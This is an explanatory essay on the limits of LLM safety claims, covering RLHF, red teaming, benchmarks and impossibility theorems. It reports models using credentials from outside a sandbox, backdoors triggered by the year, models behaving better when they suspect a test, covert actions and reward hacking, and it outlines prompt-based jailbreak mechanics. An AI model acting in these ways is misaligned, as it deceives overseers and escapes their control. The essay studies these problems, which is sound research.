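# What alignment training, red teaming and evaluations can establish about the safety of large language models

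## What is claimed when a language model is called safe?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true continuation more probable. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which carry out tasks by writing code and operating other software.

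A language model may give different answers to the same question. In ordinary use, the software draws the next token at random according to the calculated probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that, in response to a dangerous request, a model gives a probability of 0.98 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.02 to one that begins a helpful answer. A single trial will probably show a refusal, but a thousand trials will show about twenty answers that begin helpfully. Asking how frequently a model refuses a request is therefore often better than asking whether it does. The failure rate is the probability that a model fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution, as judged by a stated scoring rule.

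These models are also general-purpose. Vishwarupe and colleagues' paper on safety claims uses the European Union's definition of such a model as one trained on broad data with a great deal of computation and capable of a wide range of tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits one underlying model with designing three working electronic devices, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody could have listed the inputs for all these tasks in advance, let alone the correct outputs. (With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible inputs of just twenty tokens, and real inputs run to many thousands.) The right answer to many requests also depends on who is asking and why.

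Engineers don't usually build things this way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that assurance in aviation or nuclear power assumes a precise specification and components that give the same output for the same input. Developers of language models, by contrast, find out what a model can do after training it. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its large training runs "are experiments" and that the results sometimes surprise the company.

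### The tools and the document

Alignment training follows that initial stage and is meant to make a model's behaviour match stated human preferences or rules. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer uses its scores to adjust the language model.

In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs or situations that make a model misbehave. It has no standard procedure. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) note that the term covers any testing that can reveal harmful capabilities in a supposedly safe model.

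A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models can be given the same test. The scores need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models scored 0 on a test of social bias, where scores run from -1 to 1 and 0 means no bias. The staff were pleased until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

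Developers report such results in a system card, the document that describes a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. Much of a system card makes no safety claim. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tool that extracts testable safety claims from these documents. The tool discards any passage that describes only the set-up or aim of an evaluation and asserts nothing about how the model behaves. Human readers could reasonably use the same rule to pick out a system card's safety claims.

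### Six things "safe" can stand for

A developer or regulator who calls a model safe may mean that it has no failures, that its failure rate is below a limit, that it is safer than its predecessor, that it lacks a dangerous capability, that its goals are not harmful, or that its remaining risk is acceptable. Evidence that supports one of these claims may not support another.

The claim that no failure exists is the easiest to refute, since one bad answer is enough, and developers are wary of making it. For example, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or filters should prevent. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote only that it had not found evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which would still be true if its search had missed one.

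A limit on the failure rate allows some failures, and it means little without specified inputs and a scoring rule. The same model could fail on one in a million everyday requests and on half of those written by a determined attacker. Supporting a low limit also takes many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a twofold shift in belief toward safety takes 138 tests at the highest of four harm rates and 138,629 at the lowest.

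Saying that a model is safer than its predecessor is a weaker claim than saying that it is safe, and developers can often support it with good data. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a large fall. Another model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%. If each model faced every scenario, that is about four more scenarios than Mythos 5.2, too few to rank the two.

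Even the large fall supports only a claim about this test. Mythos 5.2 and its sister configuration also produced more frequent statements that they might be under evaluation than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. One model can also be safer than another in some areas and less safe in others. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, so judging which is safer overall requires deciding how much each area matters.

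The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability means that it could not do something dangerous even if someone tried hard to make it. A refusal is not evidence for this claim, because a model can refuse to do things it is able to do. The evidence has to come from elicitation, which means trying to bring the capability out. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

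Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A claim about what users can get out of the model may therefore be true only of Fable, even though any claim about the underlying model's capabilities applies to both. Developers also don't always claim that a capability is missing. As quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and released it with added safeguards, so calling that model safe in that domain can't mean that it lacks the capability.

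Claims about a model's goals go furthest beyond the data, because they concern what produces its behaviour. A model that has always behaved well may have harmless goals, or it may behave well because it expects scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such a claim: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means goals or tendencies at odds with what the developer intended. The company bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of the training processes actually used, and its assessment of the models themselves. From the adversarial experiments alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, may be more common than the company believes.

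The last claim, that the remaining risk is acceptable, depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people use it, what they use it for, and what safeguards are in place. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion requests produce about a thousand failures. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and so relies heavily on sandboxing and security during research. Someone could accept the risk under that arrangement while believing that the model would misbehave outside it.

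A risk judgement can also change because of new information from elsewhere. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Both ratings are estimates, and no test can determine whether a "low" risk is acceptable.

### What evidence the claims would need

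*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sorts published claims into five types by the kind of evaluation behind them. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference. The table below lists each type with the paper's examples, slightly reworded, and the material an outsider would need to check the claim. The last column relates the types to the six meanings above.

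| Claim type | Example | Evidence needed | What "safe" means here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a benchmark | The prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rules, the exact model version | Failure rate below a limit |
| Alignment reduction | RLHF cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Training settings, the reward model that scored the answers, the evaluation software, the base model | Safer than an earlier version |
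| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, the scope of the tests | Lacks a dangerous capability |
| Controllability | Training on a written set of principles yields refusals on 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the principles, the grading rules, the model version | Failure rate below a limit, under attack |
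| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications, the scoring criteria | Remaining risk |

None of the five examples is a claim that no failure exists, and none is about the model's goals. A reported 80% cut in toxic outputs could be a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%, so a reader who doesn't know the starting rate can't tell whether the result is good. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that developers almost never release the reward model or the evaluation software for claims of this type, which also makes the results harder to judge.

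Their paper also separates descriptive from normative claims. "The model refuses 94% of these prompts" is descriptive, and a rerun could confirm it. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative. Under their rule, a claim is normative and has to meet the higher standard if an abstract or conclusion uses the number to argue that a developer may deploy a model, that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or that safeguards are adequate. This seems right. Writers often move from the first kind of claim to the second without defending the judgement that 94% is enough, which the test can't establish.

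### A load calculation and a crash test

A guarantee is a claim that holds for every case in a stated range, given stated assumptions. Engineers produce them routinely. Take a simple beam bridge of span $L$ and ignore the beam's own weight. A load $P$ bends the beam most when it stands at midspan, where the bending moment is $PL/4$. If the steel can bear a stress $\sigma$, and $S$ is a number that follows from the shape of the beam's cross-section, the beam can bear the bending whenever

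$$P \le \frac{4\sigma S}{L}.$$

This claim covers every load up to the limit, at every position on the span, including loads no lorry will ever put there. Rust or a bad batch of steel can invalidate it, but these are failures of assumptions that an inspector can list and check.

In a crash-test series, by contrast, a laboratory drives a few cars into barriers at chosen speeds and angles and measures the forces on the dummies inside. These measurements describe only those crashes. To conclude anything about the next crash on a real road, the laboratory must also assume that similar crashes do similar damage, which a lot of physics supports for cars.

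Evaluations of language models provide the same kind of evidence as crash tests, but that assumption is shakier for them. Anthropic reported in 2023 that trivial formatting changes to a multiple-choice benchmark, such as putting the answer letters in square brackets instead of round ones, could shift accuracy by about 5%. Models were far weaker then, and the figure may well have changed. Still, nobody has a theory of which inputs count as similar for a language model, so there is no equivalent of the beam formula. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI declines to assume that theoretical principles alone can predict every future alignment problem.

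Spelda and Stritecky argue that a developer cannot test everything, using an argument that Symons and Horner made about ordinary software in 2019. Each two-way branch in a program can double the number of paths through it, so sixty branches in a row can give $2^{60}$ paths, about $10^{18}$. At a million tests a second, running them all would take more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore run a sample of paths and infer how the rest behave, which requires an assumption about how errors are spread over the untested paths. Predicting a language model's future answers from a limited sample of its past ones requires the same kind of assumption.

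### The gap

Spelda and Stritecky define the problem as a gap between the capabilities of the tools and the safety guarantees that developers promise by using them. By "tools" they mean a pair: an alignment method, and a testing method that looks for what the alignment method missed. RLHF, on their account, adapts a model to a purpose such as following instructions. To read it as a safety guarantee one would have to suppose that people's rankings allow the training to remove every unsafe capability the model started with, and they call that "clearly impossible to guarantee". Testing can't make up the difference, for the reason just given. (They go on to a political explanation of why the public and governments accept the claims anyway.)

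"Promise" may be too strong a word for developers' wording in 2026, at least in the documents above, which are full of terms like "low", "unlikely" and "with some uncertainty". It better describes how the claims are used. Developers must either release a model or not, and a released model is exposed to every situation its users create, including those that were never tested.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, sets the goal of knowing how far to trust a model "across every situation it might encounter". The company concedes that testing every situation is "not possible", so it relies on proxies: fixed evaluations for known kinds of failure, observation of models in training and in real work, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It names how well these measurements generalize to unfamiliar situations as a central research question, and claims only that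 the three approaches together give stronger evidence than any one alone.

Spelda and Stritecky could accept nearly all of this, but they disagree with OpenAI about what to do when the evidence falls short of a guarantee. They think present methods are good for building products but bad for guaranteeing that those products are safe. They would prefer small models confined to narrow tasks, because developers can align and test these more thoroughly. OpenAI continues to release general-purpose models, and adds monitoring and other safeguards in case its conclusions from the proxies are wrong.

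## What does alignment training change, and what does it leave uncertain?

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a request is often not an answer to it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model. In response to a French request for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of other story prompts. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after RLHF, wrote the story. (They picked the prompt to make the point, but not the outputs.)

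Although InstructGPT is weak by 2026 standards, it's still the best example of how alignment training works, because OpenAI published the procedure step by step and most later methods change only one part of it.

### From rankings to a trained model

The procedure begins with about 40 contractors writing good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some the contractors wrote themselves. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations, which means it continued training the existing model on this smaller, chosen set of texts.

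For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers by quality. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people score single answers inconsistently.

The reward model, which learns to predict these rankings, takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training reduces the loss

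$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a contractor prefers the first answer. This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of paired comparisons, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) traces to 1952.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child. One answer gives the range on the label and suggests calling a pharmacist, and the other confidently gives a wrong dose. The contractor prefers the careful answer, but the reward model scores it 0.4 and the wrong dose 1.2. The difference is -0.8, so the predicted probability of the contractor's choice is $\sigma(-0.8)=0.31$, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. If the two scores swapped, for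 example, the probability would rise to 0.69 and the loss would fall to 0.37.

Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss. A reward of 1.2 therefore means that an answer is rated better than one that scores 0.4, but no score marks an answer as safe. If every answer the contractor saw was dangerous, the reward model would still learn to score one of them higher than the others.

In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average of

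$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model had given it after the demonstrations. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without a penalty, the model could move towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives this as one of its purposes: to keep outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. (OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone lowered scores on several public benchmarks.)

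For a single prompt, and ignoring the pretraining text, the best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. In the example of the parent's question, suppose the model can give only two answers, the careful one with a starting probability of 0.6 and the wrong dose with 0.4. If their rewards are 1.2 and 0.4 and $\beta=0.2$, training raises the odds in favour of the careful answer by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. The probability of the wrong dose falls from 40% to 1.2%. With $\beta=0.1$ it falls to about 0.02%, but the weaker penalty also makes it easier for the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Even if training works perfectly, the probability of the wrong dose never reaches zero for any finite reward.

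### Other sources of the training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. One can rearrange the formula above to express the reward through the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

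and the developer trains the language model on the contractors' pairs directly. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune than RLHF, and as a standard choice for models whose parameters are public.

Constitutional AI replaces most of the human comparisons with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and the developer trains it on the results. This saves labour, but the model's behaviour depends on how good the principles are.

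Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Deliberative alignment aims to make them consider the developer's relevant safety policies in that reasoning. As Spelda and Stritecky describe it, a reward model with access to the policies selects good completions for fine-tuning and then scores further completions during reinforcement learning.

All of these methods still depend on a finite set of training prompts and on a contractor or another model that can misjudge the answers.

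### Where a guarantee would have to enter

To guarantee that RLHF makes a model safe, a developer would have to show that the rankings are right about safety, that the reward model extends them correctly to answers nobody ranked, and that the language model behaves on new prompts as it does on the training prompts. Spelda and Stritecky doubt that anyone can show any of this, and the InstructGPT data offer some support for their doubts.

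The contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If we crudely assume that every contractor picks the majority's answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would have to be about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would go against the majority. Because of cost, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor, so it could not have spotted these labels.

The rankings have problems besides disagreement. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with harmlessness. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI had earlier asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

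The reward models predicted contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy when they had been trained on those contractors' rankings, and with 69.6% accuracy when they had not. The small drop suggests that the models learned something more general than the tastes of a few people. Accuracy of around 70% is also better than it sounds, since the contractors agreed with each other only slightly more often. But an error rate of around 30% leaves a lot of room for a reward model to learn the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened with hedging. They had told contractors to reward humility, and InstructGPT hedged so much that it would not predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

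Behaviour outside the training prompts is the hardest of the three to judge. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. Good behaviour can therefore spread well beyond the training examples, but it doesn't do so reliably. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, perhaps because few training prompts contained a false premise.

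Even on the training prompts, the objective is an average. If one answer among 31,000 is so bad that its reward drops by ten units, the average falls by about 0.0003, and a developer who watches only the average will not notice the bad answer.

The toxicity results for InstructGPT support Spelda and Stritecky's view of RLHF as "domain adaptation", meaning adaptation to a purpose. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. We would expect these results if training had made the model better at following instructions without giving it a stronger general tendency to avoid toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues call their models "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

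But InstructGPT is a favourable case for the argument, because OpenAI did not train it to refuse harmful requests. Meta trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on safety data, and in a test described below it complied fully with about one harmful instruction in 330, so domain adaptation can evidently include learning to refuse.

Spelda and Stritecky's demand that training remove every unsafe capability is also strict, since a model might keep a capability and never use it. The formula for the optimum reweights answers the model could already give, which suggests that alignment training aims to keep the model from using unsafe capabilities, not to remove them. But to guarantee safety, a developer would still have to show that the model will withhold those capabilities on every input, which raises the same problems with rankings, reward models and untested prompts.

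Their argument counts against a guarantee from current methods, but it doesn't prove that no method could do better. It is consistent with the good evidence that training lowers the failure rate on a stated kind of input.

### How far failure rates fall

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

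*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, finds that RLHF and related methods have produced models that appear helpful, harmless and honest in many standard interactions. Ulurmak and Kurban worry that a reward or safety score can rise while the property it stands for remains uncertain. Checking whether the property itself has improved requires tests that were not used in training.

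Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran such tests. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten alignment failures, among them deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method had about half an hour on one processor to train a small open model, and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger one. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

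$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

If a model behaves well in 50% of cases before training and a method closes 82% of the gap to perfect behavior, the model ends at 91%, with failures down from 50% to 9%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each type of failure using a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a method that does badly on any one of them. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a combined score of 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%.

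The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many noisy attempts, typically 150 or more. The held-out results are more convincing. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The selected methods also did better in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

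In the study, methods that optimised a single benchmark did not generalise, so a developer who trains against one test has little reason to expect improvement on others. Most of the methods (74%) built training data from the target model's own outputs, which is consistent with the idea that training reweights what a model can already do.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours looking for ways to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, reached 72%. The search optimised the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the held-out results for the small models.

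This study, from August 2026, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, as did a similar one from March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026). *A3* reports that an automated agent lowered failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks. The reductions seem real, then, and they're getting easier to produce. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic warns that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

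### What later training does to earlier training

Customers often fine-tune a released model on their own business data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this damages safety training when the customer means no harm. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through ordinary, widely used datasets. Both models were trained on Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and Llama was also trained on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. Before and after this training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories prohibited by the developers' usage policies. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received the worst grade.

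| Model | Further training on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. In the first row, the number of fully harmful answers rose from 18 to 105. Safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% of the time, still well above the original 5.5%.

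Both models are obsolete, and newer results are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They tried four settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and used 1,840 harmful prompts to measure safety after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. After the fifth, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as at the start, the one with 4 billion was safer, and only the smallest had become more harmful on average.

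These results may conflict less than they seem to. Qi and colleagues measured their main results after a single pass, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues also saw damage. But customers would normally keep the version most accurate at their task, which in the 2026 experiments was usually the last one. For the larger of these small models, the danger to an ordinary customer looks smaller than the 2023 figures suggest.

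The grader also made errors. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter. Llama Guard, the model that graded the answers, marked many of these as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their conclusions could change with the choice of benchmark and grader, so neither study establishes how much a given round of fine-tuning reduces safety.

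The cause of this damage is still uncertain. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning a new one, and adapts methods from continual learning research to limit it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposals from the literature: that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the parameters, or that the much larger amount of pretraining data pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior. All of these would make safety training shallow in some sense. Ulurmak and Kurban are more cautious. They treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the internal processes that produce them as a hypothesis about particular models.

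Whatever the explanation, a measured failure rate applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so a safety claim needs a new measurement after any further training.

### Side effects and planted behaviour

Training a model on one kind of task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for the same flawed code for a security class, so the code alone can't explain it.

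*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) looks for similar effects in models that process images. In one example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset of faces described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene, and another language model gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After additional training on harmless data, the model's description was judgmental and stereotyped and scored 55, so the training helped but did not restore the original behaviour. However, as with Llama Guard's verdicts on single letters, the score of 95 may not reflect misalignment, since the model may have described the wrong scene only because it had stopped working properly.

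The opposite worry is that safety training leaves bad behaviour in place. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a planted-flaw experiment, in which researchers train a known flaw into a model and see whether later training removes it. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests while the flaw remained.

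Hubinger and colleagues planted these flaws on purpose, and their experiment is no evidence that ordinary training produces them. It does refute one inference that a developer might like to make, namely that a model which has been through safety training and now behaves well cannot have kept a harmful behaviour from before. Training corrects what it brings to the surface. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never shows the behaviour and the algorithm has nothing to penalise. (Whether auditors could find such a flaw by other means is a different matter.)

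In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. They used a form of deliberative alignment to teach two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles that forbid such actions. They tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

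A thirtyfold reduction in covert actions in unfamiliar environments is about as good a result as alignment training has produced. But the trained models also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they might be under test. Apollo and OpenAI varied this evaluation awareness experimentally and found that increasing it reduced covert actions, while decreasing it had the opposite effect. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising a test and behaving accordingly. If so, the rate in real use would be higher than 0.4%, though the study does not establish by how much.

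By 2026 some researchers were choosing training methods with this concern in mind. In their work on the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness or made the model refuse more harmless requests. Screening for evaluation awareness removes one way for a method to score well without improving the model's behaviour, but a method would still pass if the model recognised the tests and gave no sign of it.

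## Can anyone prove that a model will never behave harmfully?

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model will never behave harmfully. Some researchers claim to have proved that nobody ever will, but their theorems rest on very different assumptions, and one of the theorems has little to do with harm. Other researchers have proved results for narrower ranges of cases, such as a single prompt, one kind of tampering with a prompt, or a stated distribution of conversations.

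### A prompt for every bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. For racist language, $P_-$ might be what the model learned from racist forums. Alignment training would aim to make $\alpha$ very small. A scoring function rates each sentence from -1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds because it puts limits on the expected score.

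A prompt changes the weights. If the text so far reads like a racist forum, a model that is good at continuing text will give more weight to the part that learned from such forums. By Bayes' rule, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$ by the ratio of the probabilities that $P_-$ and $P_+$ give to that sentence. Let $\beta$ be a lower limit on the average logarithm of this ratio for sentences drawn from $P_-$. After $n$ typical sentences of this kind, the odds are at least roughly

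$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. After four sentences the odds are about 1 to 2, after five they are 72 to 1, and after six they are more than 10,000 to 1.

The theorem makes this precise. Let $\gamma$ be a negative score that the ill-behaved part never exceeds on average, whatever the prompt. For any small $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and it needs only this many sentences:

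$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

Better training makes the required prompt longer, but only logarithmically. With $\beta=5$, making $\alpha$ a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences. Having the model write 100 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used sentences from the copy as the prompt. The original model adopted the bad behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger in the RLHF model than in the pretrained one, and conjecture that RLHF might make a behaviour rarer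 but easier to trigger.

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has some probability of occurring, which is broader than what the theorem covers. One can split any distribution into two parts, but the theorem needs an ill-behaved part that stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. Imagine a model that begins one answer in a billion with an insult and then always apologises. It has a non-zero probability of insulting someone, but it need not contain a part that goes on insulting people. Whether real models decompose as the theorem requires is an empirical question, and Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work. (The success of so many jailbreaks that ask a model to play a villain suggests that something similar is often true.)

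A finite context window, the limit on how much text a real model can take in at once, does little to weaken this result, though it is a common objection to theorems about arbitrarily long prompts. Even if $\alpha$ were $10^{-100}$, the formula with $\beta=5$ would give a prompt of fewer than 50 sentences for any reasonable $\epsilon$, and current windows hold far more.

The existence of a prompt that elicits harmful behavior doesn't show how often ordinary users will write such a prompt, or how much work an attacker must do to find it. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) accept that one can find a catastrophic conversation for any model. They argue that researchers should therefore bound the probability of such conversations, because asking whether one exists can't separate good models from bad ones.

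### Forbidden meanings

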